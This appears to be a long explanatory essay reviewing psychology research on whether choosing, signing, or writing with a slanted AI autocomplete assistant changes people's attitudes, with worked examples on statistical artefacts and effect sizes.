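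Taya and colleagues avoided this problem by having participants in Singapore make all their choices before rating any faces, so they had no earlier ratings to repeat. About six minutes after choosing, participants rated each face by itself, in random order. Their liking still shifted towards the faces they had wrongly been told they chose, although on average not far enough to reverse their preferences. Memory of an earlier rating can't explain this shift, but participants may still have been influenced by remembering that they had "picked" a face.

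Participants may also report a changed attitude to please the experimenter or look consistent, and this is harder to rule out. Researchers have checked whether people who score high on compliance questionnaires accept more switches, with mixed results. A better test would have a different organisation ask for the later rating, so that participants had no reason to connect it with the experiment. Festinger and Carlsmith took this precaution in 1959 by presenting their interview as separate from the experiment.

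Philosophers have suggested a third possibility, in which the attitude does change but the change is not very mysterious. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett imagine a woman who buys a blue dress because it is bright. The shop assistant packs a grey one by mistake, and at home she tells her flatmate that she chose the grey dress because it is elegant. She may simply be wrong about her choice. On the choice-change interpretation, she now prefers the grey dress and is wrong only in thinking she preferred it all along.

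The two philosophers favour this interpretation for at least some experiments, and think it fits moral and political opinions particularly well. They argue that people who sincerely report and defend a preference should be believed unless there is a good reason not to. They also cite a 2008 study in which people who chose again between the same two faces tended to pick the one they had just defended, even though they had originally rejected it.

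Some remarks from the Tübingen experiment also suggest a change of mind. One participant said that the two photographs looked similar but the one on the screen was more vivid, and later correctly identified it as a switch. The Tübingen team, Grassi and colleagues, thinks that people often realise their choice has changed, while the philosophers think they don't.

A sincere change of mind can still be short-lived. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett compare choice blindness with research in which people listed reasons for the state of their romantic relationship. Listing reasons changed their feelings about the relationship, but people who listed none predicted its future better. Reasons that are easy to put into words can produce an opinion that doesn't reflect how someone usually feels. The philosophers suggest that giving reasons may make an attitude last mainly when the person had no prior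 attitude and no personal stake. Both conditions hold when people judge a stranger's face, but people often have existing views on a tax policy and a personal stake in it.

### How noisy ratings can look like attitude change

Sceptics have had their greatest success against the free-choice paradigm, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956. Participants rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating tends to rise and the rejected item's tends to fall. Psychologists call this "spreading", and for more than 50 years they took it as evidence that people reduce dissonance by changing their attitudes to fit their choices.

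Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), showed that people's ratings of chosen and rejected items can move further apart after a choice even if nobody's preferences change. Ratings are imprecise, so two items with the same rating are seldom equally liked. A person's choice between them therefore gives the researcher information about which one the person already liked more.

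Suppose that Ana's true liking is 8 for a blue mug and 6 for a red one, but her ratings are often a point too high or too low. The first time, she rates both mugs 7. She then chooses the blue one because she likes it more. Ben has the opposite preferences, also rates both mugs 7, and chooses the red one. If they each rate the mugs several more times, the errors will average out.

| Mug | First rating | Average later rating | Apparent change |
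|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's blue mug (chosen) | 7 | 8 | +1 |
| Ana's red mug (rejected) | 7 | 6 | −1 |
| Ben's red mug (chosen) | 7 | 8 | +1 |
| Ben's blue mug (rejected) | 7 | 6 | −1 |

Neither person's liking has changed, and each mug's average rating across the two people stays at 7. But a researcher who sorts the mugs by choice finds that ratings of chosen mugs rose by a point and ratings of rejected mugs fell by a point. The choices only revealed which ratings had been too low and which too high, yet they appear to have changed people's preferences. Comparing signers with people who refused to sign is misleading in a similar way.

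Chen and Risen demonstrated the problem by having some people rate everything twice and choose only afterwards. Their ratings still spread in the direction of the later choices, even though those choices could not have caused the spread. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated participants whose preferences never changed. The simulated ratings spread after difficult choices between equally rated items but hardly at all after easy ones. Dissonance researchers had long treated this pattern as support for their theory, because a difficult choice should cause more discomfort.

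Chen and Risen also offered a general mathematical proof. Alós-Ferrer and Shi showed in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* that the proof is incorrect as stated, although a narrower version holds. The criticism of the old experiments still stands, because the simulation and the experiments with late choices don't depend on the general proof.

Researchers have since found better ways to test whether choosing changes preferences. In one, people choose blindly, as they did in Nakamura and Kawabata's study, so the choice can't reveal what they already liked. In another, a comparison group chooses after both sets of ratings. Any spreading in that group must be an artefact, and researchers subtract it from the spreading among people who chose after the first rating but before the second.

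A third method starts with two items that a person rated equally, but doesn't ask them to choose between the two. The researcher pairs one with a higher-rated item, so that the person will probably reject it, and the other with a lower-rated item, so that they will probably choose it. Izuma and Murayama point out that the results are still biased if the researcher discards people who choose unexpectedly. The method works if the analysis includes everyone, whatever they chose.

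The corrected experiments found a smaller effect. Izuma and Murayama combined four of them and got a Cohen's d of 0.26, compared with 0.61 in an earlier review of traditional studies. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 artefact-free studies with 2,191 participants and got a d of 0.40, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.49. They found no evidence that journals had inflated the result by publishing mainly positive findings.

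*Do Choices Affect Preferences?* reports an experiment in which participants explicitly compared the items, and choosing had no detectable effect on their preferences. But the evidence as a whole suggests that choosing something makes people like it somewhat more, though less than the traditional experiments indicated.

Choice blindness experiments are less vulnerable to the artefact, as long as the analysis includes every answer the experimenters switched. The artefact can return when researchers compare the switched answers that participants accepted with those they corrected. Someone whose first rating was more extreme than their real view might accept a milder or opposite answer, then give a less extreme rating later, without having changed their mind.

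### Minutes, weeks and years

Early attempts to time the effects of choice gave conflicting results. *When Flexibility Is Stable* describes a study of books in which ratings spread apart immediately and stayed apart for half an hour. In a study of jobs, ratings did not spread at first. After four minutes people seemed to regret their choice and rated the rejected job higher, after 15 minutes they favoured the chosen job, and by 90 minutes the effect had gone. Both studies used the traditional design, so part of what they tracked may have been the artefact.

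The table compares studies that waited at least a week.

| Study | People | Interval | What people did | Result at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strandberg and colleagues, two experiments | 140 and 232 | One week | Confirmed or explained switched political answers | Switched answers had moved 4.6 and 7.3 points further than unswitched ones, out of 100 |
| Olson and colleagues | 145 recruited | One week | Explained altered answers about avoidance | Less avoidance on the altered items |
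| Watts | 79 | Two weeks | Wrote or read arguments | Change depended on verbal ability |
| Taya and colleagues | 25 | 9 to 29 days | Explained choices of faces, some switched | No effect of switching |
| Sharot and colleagues | 18 | 2.5 to 3 years | Chose between holiday destinations | Chosen destinations still rated higher |

In the Singapore study, Taya and colleagues measured how much more attractive people found the face they had originally chosen than the one they had rejected. Six minutes after choosing, this gap averaged 0.68 standard deviations when people had only chosen, 0.91 when they had also explained their real choice, and 0.38 when they had explained a switched one. An average of 16 days later, 25 of the original 32 people rated the faces again online. The three gaps were now 0.54, 0.58 and 0.55, so switching no longer seemed to make a difference.

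The effect clearly shrank, but the study was too small to show that it disappeared. The standard errors of the first and last of those later averages were 0.06 and 0.11. Treating the two as independent, the margin of error for the difference between them is about:

1.96 × √(0.06² + 0.11²) ≈ 0.25

The original effect of a switch was 0.30 (0.68 minus 0.38), so most of it could have lasted without the researchers being able to detect it.

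*Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?* (Sharot, Fleming and colleagues, 2012) reports a far more durable effect. Students in London rated 80 holiday destinations, made hypothetical choices between pairs of them, and rated them all again. They gave higher ratings to destinations they had picked from an equally rated pair, both a few minutes later and nearly three years later. In a control group, a computer made the choices at random, and these choices had no effect on the ratings.

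However, only nine people in each group took part in the final ratings. The artefact is also especially troublesome over long periods, because a preference that existed before the choice will last as long as the person's tastes do, even though a real change caused by choosing might fade. Ana liked the blue mug more all along, so she will probably still rate it higher in three years, even if choosing it changed nothing.

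Sharot and colleagues knew about this problem, so they also asked the control group to choose between the destinations after all the ratings were complete. These choices partly matched the changes in the group's ratings, which confirmed that some of the apparent change was an artefact. Izuma and Murayama question whether the comparison was fair. The control group chose about three years after its first ratings, while the other group chose on the same day as its first ratings, and nobody knows how much tastes and attention varied in the meantime. Izuma and Murayama add that Sharot and colleagues reported a significant difference between the groups' immediate ratings but not between their final ones.

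Arguments may have more lasting effects than simple choices. In *Intelligence and opinion change through active participation*, Watts (1977) had people write an essay from scratch, write one around three points he supplied, or read persuasive messages. He measured their opinions immediately afterwards and again two weeks later. Higher verbal ability went with more opinion change among people who wrote from scratch and with less among people who only read. This pattern remained after two weeks, so not everyone had returned to their original opinion. With 79 people in three groups, the study is too small to show precisely how much change survived, but it suggests the best method of persuasion depends on the person.

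Sharot and colleagues cite a 1979 experiment by Higgins, Rhodewalt and Zanna in which people who had acted against their attitudes still showed changed attitudes two weeks later. They also cite evidence that the effects of a choice can be fragile. In a 2010 study, people who washed their hands after choosing showed no change in preference. In a 1971 study, people who had experienced the option they chose no longer overvalued it, although they still undervalued the one they had rejected.

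### Why do the results differ?

One likely reason is that participants learned the truth at different times. Taya and colleagues revealed the switches at the end of the first session, so people knew about them when they rated the faces again two weeks later. Strandberg and colleagues waited until after the follow-up. Anyone who had come to like a face because they thought they had chosen it would have had a good reason to reconsider in Taya's study but not in Strandberg's. The Tokyo experiment suggests that people don't always reconsider straight away, though they might over two weeks.

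The setting also differed, because the Singapore participants gave their final ratings online, away from the researchers, and had less reason to appear consistent. They were also rating the faces of 40 strangers, which are easy to forget, whereas people who have just defended a policy can remember their reasons and may hear them again in the news.

Chaiken (1980) found that opinion change lasted longer when it was based on the content of a message than on who delivered it. Something similar might apply to false feedback. The change might last longer in people who found reasons for the new position than in people who shifted only because they believed they had already endorsed it, since reasons would still be available a week later, when the memory of having given an answer is fading.

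The 2018 political experiments fit this idea fairly well. When people had explained an answer they accepted, about a third of the shift in their attitude faded over the week, compared with nearly half when they had only acknowledged the answer. Some of this gap may be due to differences in which switched answers people accepted.

### Political attitudes after more than a week

The political choice blindness experiments by Strandberg, Hall, Rieznik and their colleagues followed people for a week at most. The multilab dissonance experiment, also about a policy, measured attitudes only on the day of the experiment. The two-week results from Watts and from Higgins and colleagues make longer-lasting political change more plausible, but those studies used different procedures, and Sharot's three-year result is about holidays.

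The two 2018 experiments each measured the effect of switching an answer only twice, a week apart, which is too few measurements to show whether its decline was levelling off. The average effect shrank by 64 percent in one experiment and 40 percent in the other. If it kept shrinking by the same proportion every week, only 0.2 and 1.6 points would remain after four weeks, too small for most people to care about. But the early drop may have come mostly from people forgetting the mark they saw on the screen, in which case the 5 to 7 points that remained after one week could be a settled change in attitude that lasts for months.

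A third measurement after a month or two would help, but researchers would have to leave people with false beliefs about their own political views for that long, perhaps through an election. Experiments in which people knowingly explain made-up answers avoid this problem, so researchers could follow participants for as long as they were willing to take part.

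## Is a signature enough? Small acts of agreement and what follows them

Most of the experiments so far gave people time to explain or argue for a position, but signing takes only a few seconds. Suppose Maria signs a petition for a cycle lane. According to self-perception theory, she may later remember signing and conclude that she cares about cycling, provided nobody paid or pressed her and she had no firm view beforehand. Dissonance theory predicts a change only if she disliked the idea and signed anyway, which few people do when they can walk on. If people persuade themselves with the arguments they produce, signing should make Maria no keener on the cycle lane than just reading the petition would. A sceptic would expect much the same, since most people who sign petitions already agree with them.

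### A small sign and a very large one

Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published the best-known research on small acts of agreement, *Compliance without Pressure*, in 1966. They tested what psychologists now call the foot-in-the-door effect, in which people who agree to a small request become more willing to agree to a large one later.

In their first experiment, a caller from a supposed consumers' group telephoned women in Palo Alto, California. He asked some of them to answer a few questions about household soaps, and put the questions to those who agreed. He made the same request to a second group, but told those who agreed that he was only lining up respondents and would call back if needed. He told a third group about the organisation and its survey but asked nothing of them. Three days later, all these women and a control group with no earlier call received a much larger request,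 which was to let five or six men into their homes for two hours to count and classify their household products.

In the second experiment, researchers went door to door asking residents either to display a three-inch sign in a window or to sign a petition to California's senators. Each request was about either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. Two weeks later, different researchers, who did not know about the first request, asked residents to have a huge, badly lettered safe-driving sign in the front yard for seven to ten days. The sign would hide most of the house. A control group received only this second request.

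| First contact | Agreed to the large request |
|---|---|
| **Experiment 1: home visit** | |
| Asked to do the survey, which then took place | 52.8% |
| Asked to do the survey, which did not take place | 33.3% |
| Heard about the survey only | 27.8% |
| None | 22% |
| **Experiment 2: huge safe-driving sign** | |
| Small sign, safe driving | 76% |
| Petition, safe driving | about 47% |
| Small sign, California's beauty | about 47% |
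| Petition, California's beauty | about 47% |
| None | under 20% |

In line with the intention-to-treat rule, these percentages include people who refused the small request, so they measure the effect of being asked. Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study* notes that the 1966 paper never reports that nearly everyone in the second experiment agreed to the small request, although some accounts say so.

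The first experiment allows a rough estimate of how agreeing to the first request affected the women who agreed. About two-thirds of those asked said they would answer the questions, and none of those who refused later accepted the home visit. If one-third of the control group would also have refused both requests, then the 22 percent who accepted the visit all came from the other two-thirds, an acceptance rate of 33 percent among those women. The comparable rates are 79 percent for women who agreed and answered the questions, and 50 percent for women who only agreed. This assumes that refusing the first request did not itself make women refuse the second.

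Of these conditions, agreeing to a survey that never happens is the closest to just signing something, but the evidence that it has an effect is weak. There were about 36 women in each group, so the 11-point difference from the control group has a margin of error of about 20 points. Women who heard about the organisation without agreeing to anything differed from the control group by half as much.

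The petitions seem to have had a larger effect, but a petition about California's beauty worked just as well as one about safe driving in getting people to accept a safe-driving sign. If signing had mainly made people care more about road safety, the safe-driving petition should have worked better. Freedman and Fraser suggested a more general change, in which someone who grants a request comes to see themselves as "the kind of person who does this sort of thing". Bem soon developed this explanation into self-perception theory.

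The second experiment was also less precise than you would expect from 112 participants. Freedman and Fraser assigned whole blocks to each condition, and neighbours tend to resemble each other, so 20 people from a few blocks provide less information than 20 people from all over town.

### How large is the effect?

Researchers have since run hundreds of experiments on the effect. James Dillard, John Hunter and Michael Burgoon combined the early ones in a meta-analysis, *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984). Even under the best conditions, the correlation between receiving the small request first and granting the large one was only 0.17, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With groups of equal size, this could mean that the small request raised agreement from 42 to 59 percent, or from 20 to 35 percent. By the same calculation, the correlation in Freedman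 and Fraser's experiments was about 0.32 for the women who had the chance to answer questions in the first one, and well above 0.5 for the people asked to display a small safe-driving sign.

According to Macmillan's *Compliance*, a textbook chapter, the technique often doubles or even triples the number of people who agree. At a correlation of 0.17, the number can double only if very few people would have agreed without it.

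The meta-analysis also found that the effect appeared only when the topic was prosocial, such as helping a charity. This seriously limits how far it can be applied to disputed policies such as taxes, where people on each side think their own position is the helpful one. The effect depended on whether people received an incentive for the first request, as one would expect from self-perception theory. But the theory also implies that people should learn more about themselves from a demanding first request than from a trivial one, and the studies showed no such pattern. Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon concluded that the theory was seriously flawed as an explanation.

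They found that the delay between the requests made no difference, but other researchers think it can. *When Saying Yes Leads to Saying No* (Guadagno, Asher and colleagues, 2001) cites earlier work in which people resisted a second request that came too soon. It also describes a reverse effect, in which granting the first request makes people less likely to grant the second. Jerry Burger's 1999 review attributes the foot-in-the-door effect to several processes, which would explain why it varies so much.

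Małgorzata Gamian-Wilk and Dariusz Dolinski repeated the household products experiment in Poland and Ukraine in 2003 and again in 2013. They report in *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* (2020) that making the small request first increased agreement to the large one in Ukraine in 2003 but not in Poland, and that neither country showed a significant effect in 2013. They add that no later study has found an effect as large as the original. People also became less willing to comply over the decade. A request to let half a dozen strangers search the cupboards may now seem so unreasonable that hardly any preparation would help. If so, the 2013 result is weak evidence about milder requests.

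### Do people see themselves differently?

Nearly all these studies measured compliance, meaning whether people granted the second request. Compliance can increase without any change in attitude. A man who has signed a charity's petition may then donate because he finds it awkward to refuse the same charity, or because he has learned that its volunteers are polite. His attitude could also change without affecting his behavior, if he comes to care more about the cause but has no money to give.

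Some experiments do fit Bem's theory indirectly. In *To comply or not comply* (1975), Mark Snyder and Michael Cunningham telephoned people and asked them to answer either eight questions, which almost anyone would agree to, or 50, which almost anyone would refuse. A different organisation then asked them to answer 30. After the small request, 51.9 percent agreed, compared with 33.3 percent of people who had received no earlier request and 21.9 percent of those who had received the large one. We would expect this if people draw conclusions about themselves from refusing as well as from agreeing. Yet the 1984 meta-analysis found that refusing a large request makes people slightly more likely to agree to a smaller one if it follows quickly, perhaps because they feel they should return the concession.

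In *People in a freezer*, Dolinski (2009) cites two more indirect results. The effect shrinks when researchers pay people for granting the first request, and when the person making that request is disabled, so that social norms clearly call for helping. Both results fit Bem's idea that people discount what they did for an outside reason.

*Does Self-Perception Change Explain the Foot-in-the-Door Effect?* (Gorassini and Olson, 1995) reports two experiments testing whether a small favour makes people feel more helpful, and whether feeling more helpful makes them grant a large request. A direct test has to measure how people see themselves between the two requests, and these experiments did. People rated themselves as more helpful when their small favour won approval, and as less helpful when they learned that everyone else was doing the favour too. But these ratings did not predict who granted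 the large request.

Before the experiment began, women rated themselves as more helpful than men did, and this difference predicted compliance, so the ratings were apparently not too crude to be predictive. Perhaps a long-standing view of oneself guides behaviour, but a brief boost to that view from doing a favour does not. Women and men may also have differed in other ways that affected compliance more than how helpful they felt.

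Burger and Caldwell (2003), in *The Effects of Monetary Incentives and Labeling on the Foot-in-the-Door Effect*, found the result that Gorassini and Olson had looked for. Their participants signed a petition about homelessness, some of them for one dollar. Paid signers saw themselves as less altruistic than unpaid ones and were less willing to help with a food drive two days later. Participants who were told they were helpful saw themselves as more altruistic and volunteered more often. A statistical analysis suggested that the change in self-image accounted for the change in volunteering.

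Dolinski knew of no other study that had succeeded in this way, and had doubts about what Burger and Caldwell's experiment showed. Its participants rated their altruism immediately after signing the petition. Researchers who waited until the next day or later had never detected a change in how participants saw themselves. The change may therefore fade within hours, or the questionnaire may produce it by prompting people to think about their character when they would otherwise have forgotten the petition. Participants also did more than most petitions require, since they wrote a short statement to the authorities about homelessness before signing. Writing the statement could have caused some of the effect.

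Dolinski also argued that if people revised their self-image after every request, the experimenter's small favour should hardly matter, because people get so many other requests in everyday life. Twelve students kept a diary for four days of every request anyone made of them, from telling the time to lending money. They recorded an average of 9.3 a day and granted 76 percent. Another twelve, who sent a text message each time, recorded 11.8 a day and granted 62 percent. The average gap between the two requests in foot-in-the-door studies is 4.4 days, according to a 1983 meta-analysis by Beaman and colleagues. At the diary group's rates, a participant would face about 40 other requests in that time and refuse about ten.

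A defender of the theory can answer that people don't learn much about themselves from telling someone the time, and that signing a petition is unusual enough to stand out. Dolinski replies that Freedman and Fraser found a strong effect even when the two requests had little in common, so what people infer about themselves can't be very specific. Gamian-Wilk, in *Self-perception as a precondition of effectiveness of the foot-in-the-door technique*, still thinks that a changed self-image can make people more compliant. She suggests that the technique has two versions, which work in different ways.

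Dillard looked for attitude change in a field experiment, *Self-Inference and the Foot-in-the-Door Technique* (1990). He varied the size of the first request and whether people carried it out or merely agreed to. Neither affected their attitudes or whether they granted the second request. His results don't support the suggestion, from Freedman and Fraser's figures, that doing the survey was more effective than agreeing to it. He still thought people might infer something about themselves from granting a request, though not in the way Bem's theory strictly requires.

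### Keeping a view is different from adopting one

A signature might make an attitude harder to change without changing the attitude itself. Charles Kiesler, an American psychologist, studied this possibility as "commitment", by which he meant the binding of a person to their acts. In *A Test of a Model for Commitment*, Kiesler and Sakumura (1966) paid people different amounts to do something consistent with what they already believed, then gave everyone a strong message arguing the other side. Those paid more resisted the message less, presumably because they felt less bound by something they had done for the money.

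Kiesler developed the idea in *The Psychology of Commitment* (1971). An act binds people more when it is explicit, when others know about it and when it is hard to undo. Isenberg and Brauer's *Commitment and Consistency* (2022) reviews later work on behaviour with similar findings. People are more likely to follow through on commitments they make publicly, actively and without pressure, and on ones they can't take back.

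Suppose two people both rate a proposed tax at 70 out of 100, and only one of them signs a statement supporting it. A week later they hear a good speech against the tax. The one who didn't sign falls to 55, while the signer falls only to 65. A survey would then show the signer as ten points more favourable, and if researchers had decided at random who signed, they would be right to attribute the difference to the signature. But signing didn't move anyone towards the tax. It made the signer more resistant to the speech. To tell resistance from persuasion, researchers need a rating soon after the signature as well as a later one, and a record of what people heard in between.

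Commitment research is most informative about people who already agreed with what they signed. Kiesler and Sakumura chose an act that matched their participants' beliefs. Someone who would rate the tax at 55 but signs a statement that corresponds to a rating of 75 has endorsed something that conflicts with their existing attitude. Signing could commit them to either position, or to neither if they regard it as a polite compromise.

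### Agreeing by doing something

Organisers sometimes circulate a draft and assume that anyone who does not object by a deadline approves. Cioffi and Garner (1996), in *On Doing the Decision*, compared this passive kind of agreement with active agreement. They asked students to volunteer for a university committee or, in another study, for a project to teach people about sex and AIDS. Some students answered by affirming their choice on two items of a form, while others answered by skipping two items that affirmed the opposite choice.

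Students who had answered actively were more committed to their decision, whether it was yes or no. In the committee study the difference was still there six weeks later, a much longer follow-up than in the political choice blindness experiments. In the AIDS project the difference affected what students later did.

The two forms may have attracted different volunteers, which would weaken the comparison. A half-hearted student might volunteer by leaving an item blank but be unwilling to write yes. Students who wrote yes would then seem more committed on average, even if writing it had changed nobody.

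Active volunteers also gave more types of reasons for their decision. Saying yes may make people look for reasons, so a signature could lead to some self-persuasion even if no one asks them for an argument. But the active volunteers might equally have had more reasons to begin with. Students who had actively refused saw themselves as more resistant to social influence, so a vote that requires an explicit yes or no may also harden opponents.

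In *Active Decisions and Pro-Social Behavior*, Stutzer, Goette and Zehnder report a large field experiment in which they asked people individually to consent or decline to donate blood. Asking them to decide substantially increased donations among those who had not fully formed their preferences beforehand. This matches Bem's view that behaviour matters most when inner cues are weak. It could also mean that people had never considered giving blood and found they were willing once they had to answer. The researchers proposed that the question both helps people form a preference and commits them.

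### What petition and pledge experiments measure

Petitions are convenient for researchers, who can randomly assign people to receive one. In *Fund-Raising on the Web* (2001), researchers invited 1,008 people from email lists to visit a humanitarian organisation's website. Some visitors were asked to sign a petition before they were asked for a donation, while others went directly to the donation request. The petition made people more likely to comply with that request.

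Burger and Guadagno (2003), in *Self-Concept Clarity and the Foot-In-The-Door Procedure*, asked some students to sign a letter to the president encouraging aid for the homeless. A few days later, they telephoned these students, and others who had not seen the letter, to ask for help with a food drive. Students with a clear and stable idea of who they were agreed more often if they had first signed the letter, but students without one did not show this usual effect. This does not fit easily with self-perception theory, since people who are unsure of themselves should learn the most from their own behaviour. But what they learn may be less likely to last several days.

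Public statements don't always affect behaviour on their own. For *Using Cognitive Dissonance to Encourage Water Conservation* (1992), Dickerson and colleagues approached people at a campus sports centre during a water shortage campaign. Some made a public commitment urging others to take shorter showers, some were reminded of times they had wasted water, and some did both. Only those who did both took significantly shorter showers than the control group.

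Isenberg and Brauer describe other pledges that did work. For example, people who signed an oath of honesty at the start of a survey gave more accurate answers. This oath is a promise about the signer's own conduct, so people can keep it without changing their opinions.

These experiments measured donations, offers of help, shower times and truthful answers. A donation after a petition shows that people were willing to do more for the cause, but not whether they agreed with the petition more than when they first read it. When the comparison group sees no petition, as with the fund-raising website, the result combines the effects of reading the petition and signing it.

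### A single signature without reasons

The best evidence that simply agreeing to a statement can change a political attitude comes from the acknowledge condition of the 2018 choice blindness experiments, where people only confirmed a switched answer. But those who accepted the answer apparently took it for their own earlier opinion, whereas people who sign a statement know that someone else wrote it. Petition experiments involve real signatures, but they mostly measure whether people later do favours, not whether their attitudes change. Even together, these studies don't show that signing a political statement shifts attitudes by the 5 to 7 points found for switched answers.

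We also can't safely conclude that a signature does nothing. Suppose the true effect of signing is two points on a 100-point scale, with a standard deviation of 20 (a Cohen's d of 0.1). To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, a study would need about 1,570 people who only read the text and another 1,570 who read it and are then asked to sign. Freedman and Fraser had around 20 people in each petition group. An effect too small to detect in most laboratory studies could still matter to an organiser who collects 100,000 signatures on a closely divided question.

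Signing the petition probably makes Maria somewhat more likely to hand out leaflets for the cycling campaign if someone asks her next week. If she already liked the idea of a cycle lane, signing may also make her harder to talk out of it, especially if her name appears on a public list. Both effects can happen without her liking the cycle lane any more than she did before she signed.

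## Text written by AI: writing assistants and group statements

Someone who signs a petition approves a text that somebody else wrote, but authorship is less clear when a person writes with an AI assistant. The assistant suggests half a sentence, and the writer accepts it, adds a reason and posts the result under their own name. Within a minute, the writer has read an argument, accepted it and written part of it. Several experiments have tested whether this changes what people think. There is less evidence on groups that approve an AI-drafted statement, and most of it comes from one set of British experiments.

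### Writing with a biased assistant

In an early experiment, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote unaided. Everyone else had an assistant, built on the early OpenAI language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue the text whenever they paused. They could accept a suggestion word by word or ignore it. Hidden instructions made the model argue in one group that social media was good for society and in another that it was bad.

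People who used the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue in a given sentence that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the opposite direction. Attitudes measured later in the session also shifted, but less. In the control group, 35 percent said that social media was good for society, compared with 45 percent of people who had used the favourable assistant (d = 0.22). The critical assistant shifted attitudes the other way by a similar amount (d = 0.19).

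On average, people wrote 63 percent of their sentences without any help and accepted only 11.5 percent whole from the assistant. Few noticed its slant, and even when the assistant contradicted their own view, more than half agreed that its suggestions were balanced and reasonable.

The researchers did not ask for attitudes beforehand, because stating a view might have committed people to it. They asked at the end what people had thought before taking part, and these answers also differed between the groups, by 0.14 standard deviations. People may have misremembered their old view as closer to their new one, as students did in Bem and McConnell's 1970 experiment. But the groups could also have differed slightly from the start, in which case some of the measured shift existed before people wrote anything.

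Jakesch and colleagues suggest self-perception as one possible explanation, and point out that the assistant strongly influenced people who accepted many of its suggestions. But people accepted more suggestions when they already shared the view the assistant promoted, so this is another comparison between people who differed beforehand. The experiment also had no group that only read the assistant's arguments.

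### Is reading the arguments enough?

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, fixed both problems in two experiments published in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, all in favour of testing. Others read a fixed list of the model's arguments and then wrote unaided, and a control group had no help. On a five-point scale, people who received suggestions ended up almost half a point more favourable to testing than the control group. Reading the list had a weaker effect.

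This is the closest these studies come to separating reading from taking part. It suggests that taking part adds something, but doesn't show what. People may have read the suggestions more carefully than they would a list, which is easy to skim, because each suggestion appears just when the writer needs the next sentence and continues what they have already typed. They may also have inferred their view from the text they accepted, or persuaded themselves by building on it.

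Accepting the assistant's text does not seem necessary for attitudes to shift. About 30 percent of people with the assistant accepted none of its words, and their attitudes still shifted. They were not a random subset, since they chose to reject the suggestions. But many of them presumably disagreed with the assistant already, so this selection is less likely to explain their shift.

In the second experiment, the researchers measured the attitudes of 1,097 people weeks before asking them to write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who received slanted suggestions from GPT-4 shifted towards the assistant's position, while the control group did not shift. The result is therefore unlikely to reflect differences that already existed between the groups.

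The researchers warned some people about the bias before they began and others immediately after they finished, but neither warning reduced the shift. This is surprising if people normally resist persuasion once they recognise it. One reason may be that the warnings were about the assistant, while people were judging arguments that had become mixed up with their own. People also have little reason to discard an argument they think is fair when they learn where it came from, and Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of the people who had AI support called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

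Neither experiment included a delayed follow-up, so the shift could have faded within days. The results also don't settle which theory is right. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that dissonance, self-perception or "biased scanning" could explain them. In biased scanning, which is close to self-persuasion, arguments for one side come to mind more easily. The assistants ran on models that are now several generations old, and people might respond differently to the fluent and better-informed suggestions of current ones.

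Interviews give some idea of how a suggestion can affect writers even if they don't accept it. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) had 19 people write with a slanted assistant, then replayed the session to them and asked what they had been thinking. Suggestions often arrived before the writers had worked out what they wanted to say. The writers turned to judging the suggestion, then elaborated on its idea. They still felt in full control because they could always edit the text.

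The same researchers analysed logs from 1,291 writing sessions. When the assistant raised a topic, the finished essay was more likely to mention it, even after they accounted for text that the writer had accepted directly. Some of this link may reflect the writer's influence on the assistant, since the model bases its suggestions on what the writer has already typed. But the interviews suggest a process similar to that in Janis and King's improvised talks, except that those students knew somebody had given them a side to argue.

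### Approving an AI version of one's own opinion

People can also approve text that an AI wrote for them without writing any of it themselves. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) studied this with 1,501 British adults. For each of three political propositions, participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the participant's own paragraph. The researchers asked participants to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, and then to choose between it and their own.

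Participants preferred the AI's version to their own paragraph in 63.0 percent of 4,503 cases, preferred their own in 15.7 percent, and had no preference in the rest. They had already written their own, so laziness does not explain the choice. In just over half of the cases where they preferred the AI's version, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did. They edited the AI's version in 23 percent of cases, and most of those edits were minor.

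The paragraphs that the writers approved slightly misrepresented them. Separate readers, who did not know which paragraphs were which, judged the writers to be 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale when they read the AI-assisted version, and 7.8 points more confident. The readers' impressions also matched the writers' descriptions of themselves less well when AI had helped, which suggests that the AI had not simply brought out strong views that the writers had expressed too weakly.

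Most writers said they did not want AI to make their political views seem more extreme. But in a follow-up study with 669 new writers, a warning that AI tends to do this did not change how often they edited the AI's paragraph or how often they preferred it. Another study used a model trained on the earlier ratings to pick drafts closer to each writer's own stance. This cut the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4, but writers also preferred the AI's version less often, in 48.8 percent of cases instead of 58.9 percent. The more faithful drafts also made writers seem less clear and less confident, and people apparently minded that more than the exaggeration.

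These results show what people will approve, but not whether approving it changes their attitudes. The writers rated their agreement with each proposition at the start, and Röttger and colleagues describe no second rating. Someone who rated a proposition 70 and approved a paragraph that sounded like a 75 may have stayed at 70 or moved to 75. Even a second rating would have been hard to interpret, because every writer both wrote a paragraph and reviewed an AI version, so there was no comparison group that only wrote.

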